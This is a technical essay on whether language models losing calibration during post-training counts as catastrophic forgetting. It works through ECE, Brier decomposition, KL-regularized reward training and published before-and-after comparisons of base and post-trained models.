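# Is the loss of calibration in post-training a form of catastrophic forgetting?

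## Calibration, post-training and catastrophic forgetting

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (piece of text). Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text to produce a base model. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Base models are often calibrated, which means that when they assign a probability of 70% to their answers, about 70% of those answers are right. Post-trained models usually aren't calibrated and tend to be too confident.

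One explanation for the loss of calibration is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) gives this explanation for language models fine-tuned as text classifiers. A rival explanation attributes the loss to the goal of post-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores best by always guessing. On this view, the model learns to sound sure because post-training rewards it, not because post-training accidentally damages what the model learned before.

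Whether the loss of calibration is a form of forgetting determines which repairs are worth trying. If it is, techniques that preserve old abilities should also preserve calibration, and a developer could apply them without changing what the training rewards. If the training objective is at fault, those techniques can help only by limiting how far training moves the model toward that objective, and the direct repair is a better objective. The word "forgetting" in the literature is not a reliable guide to the cause, since *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "calibration forgetting" but traces overconfidence to the training signal.

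*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that two models that are both right 90% of the time can differ a great deal in use. Low confidence warns users of likely errors only if a model's confidence tracks its correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration figures in none of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them. For most current models, then, outsiders have to measure calibration themselves.

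### Measuring calibration

Formally, a model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Calibration describes a set of answers, not a single one, and is separate from accuracy. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated.

The most common measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (often ten bins of equal width), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

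$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 50 questions at confidence 0.9 and another 50 at confidence 0.6, and gets 30 right in each group. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, a gap of 0.3. The second bin has no gap, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

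A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. This model could do so by putting 0.6, its overall accuracy, on all 100 answers. A second model might also get 60 right but put 0.9 on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence separates good answers from bad ones, an ability called resolution. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects this difference. Lower is better, and the model that always puts 0.6 scores 0.24, while the second model scores 0.15.

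Another common measure, AUROC, measures only resolution. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always puts 0.6 scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the second model scores 0.81. If a study of post-training reports only ECE, readers can't tell whether training damaged the ranking of the answers or only the confidence values assigned to them.

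Miscalibrated probabilities are often easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, by a single fitted number. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the top answer. Guo and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this method, the simplest they compared, was often also the most effective.

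### Three kinds of confidence

All these measures need a confidence score for each answer. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods for getting this score into three groups, by whether it comes from token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or the model's own statement of its confidence.

Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the answer itself. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the answer's letter. For a longer answer, it is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, though researchers often take their geometric mean instead so that long answers don't score low just for being long. Different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question asks for the capital of France.

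To measure sampled confidence, researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most frequent answer comes up in 6 of 10 samples, so the score is 0.6. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question and used a second language model to group answers written in ordinary prose by meaning.

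Verbalized confidence is the number a model outputs when prompted to state its confidence. It is the only one of these scores that ordinary users see.

A finding about one kind of confidence may not hold for another, and even a single kind depends on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open post-trained models on four question sets. They kept every answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Mean token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. With the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, they were overconfident in all 20. In 8 of the 20, the change of context also reversed whether token-probability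 or verbalized confidence had the lower ECE.

The effect was weaker in the base versions of the same five models, which complicates any comparison of a model before and after post-training. If the prompt also changes, it may cause part of the apparent damage. Even an identical prompt may not affect the two versions equally.

### Why pretraining favors calibration

Pretraining minimizes log loss, or cross-entropy: for each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose that after a certain kind of question the answer "yes" follows in 70% of cases, and that the model gives "yes" a probability p. The expected loss is

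$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p)$$

When an answer is right 70% of the time, the expected log loss from giving it probability p has the derivative −0.7/p + 0.3/(1−p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. The loss is 0.61 there, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, so it rises quickly with overconfidence. Accuracy only counts whether the top answer is right, so it is the same at all three probabilities.

That describes an ideal model, but real models come from a limited family of functions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing a proper loss over such a family can produce a badly calibrated model. The paper's counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. On two overlapping classes of points, the best-fitting curve is severely miscalibrated, although always predicting 0.5 would be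 perfectly calibrated.

A model must be approximately calibrated if it is locally optimal in the sense that no smooth adjustment of its output probabilities would lower the loss by much. Deep neural networks plausibly meet this condition, because a few extra layers are enough to compute such an adjustment, and training would probably have already made any that easily lowered the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to whole answers. A model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its loss by shifting a little probability away from its favorite answer whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment helps. Applying this to pretrained models requires the mild assumption that pretraining has exhausted these gains. Kalai and colleagues use calculus to reach a similar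 result. They take every text to which the model gives more than a certain probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and renormalize. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is equal in magnitude to the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and their true share. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the difference is too. This result covers only a single threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

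The theory also predicts when base models will be poorly calibrated. A model can learn the adjustment only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it produces the first token. This is easy when the question asks for a capital city and hard when it is a math problem that takes ten steps. As they had predicted, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly and poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step on math. When reasoning step by step, the models were underconfident, because their most frequent answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers.

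The argument does not apply to verbalized confidence. Log loss trains a base model to predict which percentage a writer would put after "I am sure to about", and that percentage may have little to do with how often the model is right. Poor stated percentages after post-training therefore do not prove that anything was lost, unless the base model's stated percentages have been checked and found to be good.

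Training with a proper loss can also fail to produce calibration when a network trains too long on too little data. Guo and colleagues found that as neural networks had become more accurate, their calibration had got worse. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this, for image classifiers, to the size of the datasets. The networks fitted their training examples so closely that a low loss on those examples no longer implied a low loss on new ones. Pretraining mostly avoids this problem because it uses a vast amount of text, often in a single pass. Supervised training on a few thousand examples, repeated several times, might not. A network trained from scratch on a single dataset has no earlier task to forget, so at least one well-known kind of overconfidence does not involve forgetting.

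### The stages of post-training

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, then run one or more stages based on preferences or rewards, according to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. The loss is the same log loss as in pretraining, but the dataset has far fewer texts, in a much narrower style.

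Preference training starts with people, or another model, choosing the better of two replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce replies with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

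Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference judgments with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program tests each attempt, for example by checking whether the final number matches the known answer or whether the code runs. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the program checks only the result, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

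In on-policy distillation, a newer method, a student model writes a reply and is trained to match a teacher's token probabilities at each point in it. In the versions that Zhang and colleagues study, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution. The student therefore learns to match the confidence of a teacher that was given information the student doesn't have.

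Supervised fine-tuning is the only one of these stages that keeps the plain log loss on given text, which the calibration argument requires. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though their theory does not rule it out.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its usual test

Research on forgetting in neural networks is decades older than language models. French (1999) reviews the first ten years of that research in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, and credits McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with bringing the problem to notice. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it had thoroughly learned them. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, the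 share of correct answers on the ones sums dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first list, but they forget it gradually.

French's review attributes catastrophic forgetting to the same feature that makes these networks useful, a single set of weights that holds everything the network has learned. After the network has learned the ones, training on the twos moves the weights to values that work for the twos, and the new error signal doesn't measure the harm to the old sums. Even a small change in the weights can do a lot of harm. This effect, in which updates for a new task change weights that an old ability depends on, is called interference. It is weaker where the old and new material use different parts of the network, and some early work found that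 it disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample from a domain with plenty of regular structure. Language is such a domain, which is one reason not to assume that a pretrained language model forgets as abruptly as McCloskey and Cohen's small network did.

To test for catastrophic forgetting, researchers usually measure a network's performance on an old task, train it on a new task, and measure its performance on the old task again. To apply this test to calibration, they would measure a base model's ECE or Brier score on a fixed set of questions, post-train the model, and repeat the measurement with the same questions and the same kind of confidence.

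French describes a second test, which Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced in 1989. It measures how long a network takes to relearn the old material. They often found that a network with no correct answers left could recover them after very little retraining. Later work found cases of deeper loss, and researchers came to report both measures. Researchers have since drawn the same distinction for language models. Hou and colleagues cite a finding that part of the apparent forgetting after fine-tuning is "spurious", meaning that the model still has the knowledge and has only stopped applying it to the task.

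Forgetting can also damage a model's probability distribution over outputs, not just its ability to give right answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) defines one form, mass forgetting, as the trained model putting no probability on the old behavior. A model that has become overconfident has moved too much probability onto one answer, but it usually still puts some on the old behavior.

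Hou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to disturb old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning on other people's text. If calibration were an old ability like any other, we would expect supervised fine-tuning to cause most of its loss. The argument from log loss implies that reinforcement learning should harm calibration more, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the proper loss and reinforcement learning gives it up.

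Of the many defenses against forgetting, four kinds are relevant to calibration. Weight consolidation penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its importance for earlier learning. Replay, which French and his contemporaries called rehearsal, mixes earlier data into later training. KL anchoring penalizes differences between the output probabilities of the model in training and those of a reference model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Model merging combines the weights of the base model and the post-trained model after training.

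## What it would mean for calibration loss to be forgetting

The claim that a model has forgotten its calibration covers both what caused the loss and what happened to the model's information. Either part can be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### Cause and fate

Post-training might harm calibration accidentally through interference, or because its objective favors confidence. Interference would occur if, for example, the updates that teach a model to write polite replies changed weights that it also uses to spread probability over possible answers. He and colleagues propose interference as the cause in fine-tuned text classifiers. If the objective is the cause, then its best solution is itself overconfident, and training would move the model toward overconfidence even if no two tasks shared a weight.

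Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the loss of calibration to the preference-training objective. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, preference training tends to push the model's own preference for that reply above 70%, an effect known as preference collapse. The researchers argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. Overconfidence on those questions is a side effect, since preference training never rewarded it there. But it is still a tendency the model learned from the objective, which is different from losing a skill because something overwrote it.

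Post-training could erase a model's uncertainty information, or it could leave the information in the model but no longer visible in its confidence. Suppose a base model assigns 0.8 confidence to its answers about capital cities and 0.4 to its answers about minor battles, and both figures match its accuracy. After post-training, it might assign 0.99 to the first group and 0.95 to the second. Those numbers are far too high, but they still show which answers deserve more trust. If it instead assigned 0.9 to every answer, its confidence would no longer distinguish the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones.

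Interference can do accidental damage while leaving the information intact, as would happen in spurious forgetting, where the old knowledge is still there but unused. A reward for confidence can erase information, for instance by pushing every probability to 1. Developers need to know what caused the loss to prevent it in the next model, and whether the information survives to know if they can easily repair the model they have.

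Each answer leads to different predictions:

| | Cause: interference | Cause: objective rewards confidence | Fate: erased | Fate: retained but not expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on untrained tasks | Likely, and uneven | Mostly on tasks that resemble the rewarded ones | No prediction | No prediction |
| Direction of error | Too high or too low | Too high | Confidence stops tracking accuracy | Confidence shifts but still tracks accuracy |
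| Rescaling the confidence | Partial repair, since the damage varies between questions | Good repair, if the reward tracks correctness | Closes the average gap but can't restore resolution | Recovers most of the base model's Brier score |
| Protecting old data | Prevents the loss at little cost to the new task | Helps only by limiting progress on the new objective | Works only during training; later the model must relearn | A brief review afterwards is enough |
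| Changing the reward | Little effect | Prevents the loss | The model has to learn its uncertainty again | A little retraining is enough |

Some of these predictions do not cleanly separate the causes. Overconfidence fits the objective account, but interference can also produce it. A model whose accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same becomes overconfident, even though training did not reward overconfidence. The direction of the error therefore helps identify the cause only when accuracy has stayed about the same.

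Replay is also an ambiguous test. Mixing pretraining text into post-training could preserve calibration either by protecting the old weights or by bringing back log loss, the proper scoring rule that favored calibration during pretraining. Changing the reward is a better test of cause. An experimenter can keep the model, the questions and the amount of training the same, and see whether the overconfidence goes away when the reward penalizes confident wrong answers.

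### Why a calibration score cannot show erasure

The Brier score has a standard decomposition into three parts. Sort the answers into groups that share the same confidence. Let $w_k$ be the share of all answers in group k, $c_k$ their confidence, $a_k$ their accuracy, and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. Within one group, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome is

$$a_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-a_k)c_k^2 = (c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

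Averaging this over the groups and rearranging the last term gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability squares the gap that ECE measures, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, not on confidence.

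Now take the capital cities and the minor battles, with equally many questions in each group and accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4. Overall accuracy is 0.6, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The base model's confidence matches its accuracy, so its reliability term is zero. Its resolution is 0.04, because each group's accuracy is 0.2 away from the average and 0.2 squared is 0.04. The two possible post-trained models give exactly the same answers and differ only in confidence:

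| Model | Confidence in the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | Best Brier score after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Post-trained, information retained | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.169 | 0.04 | 0.369 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Post-trained, information lost | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The model that lost the information has a better Brier score and a better ECE than the model that kept it. A study reporting that post-training raised ECE from 0 to 0.37 therefore shows that the confidence values are wrong, but not whether the information survived. A low ECE doesn't show that the information survived either. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a model that guesses at random among four options has an ECE of zero if it puts 25% on each.

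The last column is more useful. To relabel a model's confidence, an evaluator replaces each value with the accuracy of the answers given with that confidence. Replacing 0.99 with 0.8 and 0.95 with 0.4 returns the first post-trained model's Brier score to the base model's 0.20. For the second, the best change is to replace 0.9 with 0.6, which leaves a Brier score of 0.24. Relabeling brings the ECE of both models to zero, so an evaluator who used ECE alone would count both as fully repaired.

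The choice of bins and the choice of recalibration method can each make information the model still has look lost. With ten bins of equal width, confidences of 0.99 and 0.95 land in the same bin, and the computed resolution drops to zero even though the model still separates the groups. AUROC avoids this because it uses the ranking directly. It is 0.71 for the base model and the first post-trained model, and 0.5 for the second. Temperature scaling has a different limit. When there are two possible answers, it can never bring the top answer's probability below 0.5, so it can't turn 0.95 into 0.4. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of erasure unless a more flexible relabeling also fails.

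### What reward training does to a calibrated model

The objective account needs a reason for the best solution to be overconfident. A short calculation supplies one for reinforcement learning, which in its common form maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability for answer y, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. The objective is

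$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, and β sets how much the divergence costs. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The terms that don't depend on y only affect the normalization, so

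$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes this derivation and describes the result as the base model's distribution tilted by the reward. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) found the formula in control theory, and researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered it.

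Suppose a calibrated base model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a grader pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can't tell which questions of this kind have the first answer and which have the second, or it would have given different probabilities. Across all of them, the first answer earns 0.6 on average and the second earns 0.4. Each answer's reward is then its chance of being right, and the new log-odds are

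$$\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \frac{0.6-0.4}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 this is 0.405 + 2, and the first answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.917. With β = 0.04 it rises to 0.9955. The answer is still right only 60% of the time. The calculation covers only this kind of question, with no other tasks or shared weights, so a correct grader and a calibrated starting point can produce severe overconfidence without any interference.

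The information survives this change. Multiplying each new probability by $e^{-R(y)/\beta}$ and renormalizing gives back 0.6 and 0.4 exactly. That requires knowing the rewards, but here there is also a way to do it without them. If the first answer starts at probability p and each reward is the chance of being right, the new log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

The final probability always increases with p, so a single curve can map it back to the starting probability for every question. Temperature scaling comes close to that curve. With β = 0.1, dividing the new log-odds by 6 gives 0.60, 0.69 and 0.85 for questions that started at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. If the objective account is right, rescaling should therefore work well, at least when the reward depends only on correctness.

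In practice the information can be hidden or lost in several ways, one of which is limited precision. With β = 0.04, a starting probability of 0.6 becomes 0.9955 and a starting probability of 0.7 becomes 0.99998. These can still be distinguished using token probabilities, but mostly not using sampled confidence, because even at 0.9955 all 50 samples in a set agree about 80% of the time. The same model could therefore seem to have lost the information when confidence is measured by sampling, even though it is still present in the token probabilities.

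The reward may also depend on things other than correctness, such as tone or length. Suppose β is 0.1, and one question starts at 0.6 with a reward gap of 0.5 between its two answers, mostly because of style, while another starts at 0.8 with a gap of only 0.1. The first ends at 0.9955 and the second at 0.916, which reverses their order. Someone who knew the rewards could recover the original probabilities, but relabeling the final ones alone would not recover them. A drop in resolution therefore shows that this kind of confidence has lost information, though the model may still have it.

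Without a penalty (β = 0), the inverse doesn't exist. The expected reward in the example is then 0.6 times the first answer's probability plus 0.4 times the second's, which is highest when the first answer has probability 1. The first answer would also end at 1 if it had started at 0.9, so its starting probability can't be recovered from the output. This case matters because some researchers now recommend dropping the penalty for models that reason at length, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes.

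Dymetman also shows why a small penalty may preserve less than the formula suggests. The reward is 1 for outputs that pass a check and 0 for the rest, and several outputs can pass. As β shrinks toward zero, the ideal solution approaches the base model restricted to passing outputs, with the ratios between their probabilities unchanged. In one example, a base model gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. The probabilities of those three approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

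Real networks usually can't represent that solution exactly, so training can only approximate it. Dymetman compares a distribution that nearly matches the ideal ratios and passes 93% of the time with another that passes 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on a single output. If β is small enough, the lopsided one scores higher on the objective. We therefore need experiments with KL penalties to find out how much information survives training.

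*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the probability distribution over the first token of the reply became steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning, which is the predicted direction. The RL-trained model's lead over the supervised fine-tuned one also shrank when each got more attempts and only the best counted, which suggests that part of the improvement came from concentrating probability on good replies. But concentration alone doesn't show miscalibration, because accuracy could have risen along with it.

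If the pressure comes from expected reward, a different objective should remove it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. Its alternative is to divide each outcome's reward by the model's current probability for that outcome, so that training leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the two-answer example, these would be 0.6 and 0.4. The model would stay calibrated without any protection for its old weights, as the last row of the first table predicts if the objective is the cause.

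### Broad and narrow definitions of forgetting

Many researchers define forgetting without mentioning what caused the loss or what happened to the lost ability. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's average score on general benchmarks before and after preference training, and counts any drop as catastrophic forgetting. The alignment tax is the loss of general ability that often comes with such training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also studies the tax as a kind of forgetting. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as a rise in log loss on old tasks.

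These broad definitions can give different results for calibration. All three models in the Brier example give the same answers, so by a definition based on benchmark accuracy, none of them has forgotten anything. Log loss on whether the answers are right is 0.59 for the base model, 1.37 for the model that kept its information and 0.98 for the one that lost it. By a definition based on this loss, both post-trained models have forgotten, and the one whose confidence still helps tell right answers from wrong ones has forgotten more.

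Prashant and colleagues found such a split in Qwen3-4B, a small post-trained model. They taught it facts about 200 invented authors, using a method that lowers the learning rate whenever the training loss is high. Its scores on four general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points on average, so by that measure it had forgotten nothing. But the Brier score of its verbalized confidence, on questions that test for common misconceptions, got worse by 9.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse by 14.7 points, so the method protected calibration only partly. Accuracy on the benchmark that supplied those questions fell by only 2.6 points under the method, so the worse Brier score probably came mostly from changes in the model's confidence.

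Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting much more narrowly, as an unintended failure of optimization in which new updates overwrite old knowledge that only retraining can restore. Roitman distinguishes this from the alignment tax, an expected drawback of making a model safe and helpful, in which the knowledge is still there but harder to bring out. The book places forgetting mainly in supervised fine-tuning and the tax mainly in preference training.

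Calibration loss doesn't fit neatly as either forgetting or a tax. Developers don't set out to make models overconfident, which suggests forgetting, but the objective may reward overconfidence, which suggests a tax. Roitman's explanation of the tax doesn't fit calibration either. Roitman attributes the tax to the KL penalty, which holds the model close to its reference and flattens its outputs, and suggests lowering β to reduce it. In the calculation above, however, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.04 makes overconfidence worse, because the reference model is the calibrated one.

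Roitman proposes several tests to distinguish forgetting from a tax. If careful prompting or a few worked examples restore an ability, the model still has it. This test also works for calibration if the researcher checks resolution as well as the average gap. Another test measures perplexity, a function of the average log loss, on text like that used in pretraining. Roitman interprets a spike as forgetting and a stable value as a tax. This test can mislead for calibration because log loss also rises when a model has lost no information and has only become too confident, as in the example where it rose from 0.59 to 1.37.

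The narrow definition, which requires complete erasure, is also stricter than the one in the older research and would exclude several of the classic cases. The small networks that French reviewed could often relearn a lost task after very little retraining, so some of the information must have survived, but researchers still called this catastrophic forgetting.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, try to separate forgetting from performance. They argue that a learner that revises its predictions for good reason hasn't forgotten anything, and that a learner can lose knowledge without an immediate drop in its scores. They test for forgetting by training a learner on data drawn from its own predictions. This data contains nothing new to the learner, so if its predictions change on average, it has lost something.

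An exact Bayesian learner passes this test. Suppose its prior and observations together amount to seven yeses and three noes, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. One more "yes" would raise this to 8/11, and one more "no" would lower it to 7/11. The average of these two values, weighted by the learner's own probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, is still 0.7. Reward training that drives an answer's probability from 0.6 toward 1 would presumably fail, because the probability keeps rising even when outcomes match what the model already expects.

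This definition therefore probably counts reward-driven overconfidence as forgetting, even where a simple formula could reverse it. It also covers only information that affects the learner's predictions, so if a model still held its old uncertainty internally but never used it, the definition would treat that information as absent. Sanati and colleagues give a principled account of when learning is inconsistent, but their account can't distinguish erased information from information the model retains without expressing.

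### Giving an answer and judging it to be right

Another objection to the whole comparison is that a post-trained model's token probabilities may no longer be estimates of how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 80% likely and answer B 20% likely. An assistant that always gives A is right 80% of the time. One that gives A in 80% of its replies and B in the rest is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A useful assistant should therefore give A every time, so its probability of giving A should be close to 1 even though the chance that A is right is 0.8.

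A base model's token probabilities are predictions about text, and on a clear factual question they can also serve as estimates of which answer is right. After post-training, they describe a policy for choosing replies. The rise in ECE may therefore come partly from treating these probabilities as the model's beliefs about which answer is right, and the model might not have forgotten anything.

The gap between the probability that an answer is correct and the likelihood of generating it is widest when a model reasons before it answers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that answer tokens can be very likely after a wrong line of reasoning. For example, once a model has written a sum that comes to 42, "42" is almost certain to follow, even if the model set up the sum incorrectly.

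Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that any of the usual measures reveals a model's degrees of belief, even if it has them. Token probabilities are probabilities of words, not of the propositions a model might believe. Asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a model might put 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", and no obvious rule combines these into one degree of belief. The probabilities also change with the wording of the question and the temperature setting. Keeling and Street are also skeptical of verbalized confidence, since the model samples that number and might have produced a different one. They think repeated sampling is somewhat better if it uses the training temperature and doesn't exclude likely tokens for ranking too low, but they still see no established mechanism that ties the spread of answers to a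 belief.

The objection is right that overconfident token probabilities don't prove that a model has lost its sense of what it knows. The change can still do harm, because software that used those probabilities to flag doubtful answers would stop working. The advantage of always giving the best answer also can't explain verbalized confidence that is far too high. A model that always gives its best answer can still report an 80% chance of being right, and a reward for accurate percentages would favor that report when 80% is accurate.

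Researchers can test whether the information survives post-training without deciding what a model believes. They can check whether some fixed procedure, applied to the post-trained model's outputs or internal activity, separates its right answers from its wrong ones as well as the base model's confidence did. In the Brier example, confidence values of 0.99 and 0.95 pass this test, because anyone who knows the relabeling can tell the answers that are right 80% of the time from those that are right 40% of the time.

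## Released models before and after post-training

Many developers publish the weights of both a base model and its post-trained version, so anyone can ask both the same questions and compare their calibration. This is the usual test for forgetting, except that the researchers don't control the training. In most comparisons the post-trained model is much more overconfident, but the size of the change depends on the model family, the task and the kind of confidence.

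### Token probabilities on multiple-choice questions

The best-known comparison is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, to test GPT-4 before and after post-training. It sorted the probabilities that each version gave to options A, B, C and D into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, and the post-trained model's calibration was significantly worse. Post-training hardly changed accuracy on the report's multiple-choice exams, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already described an RLHF model that looked very miscalibrated until the researchers rescaled its probabilities with a single temperature.

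Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, made the same comparison for three families of open models to prepare for merging each pair. Their main benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions than MMLU and ten options instead of four.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
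| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

ECE rose in all eight pairs, while accuracy rose in four and fell in four. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. For the post-trained Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy was 40%, that implies a mean confidence of about 0.93. Its 2.6-point drop in accuracy can explain only about 0.03 of its 0.51 rise in ECE, so nearly all of the rise came from higher confidence.

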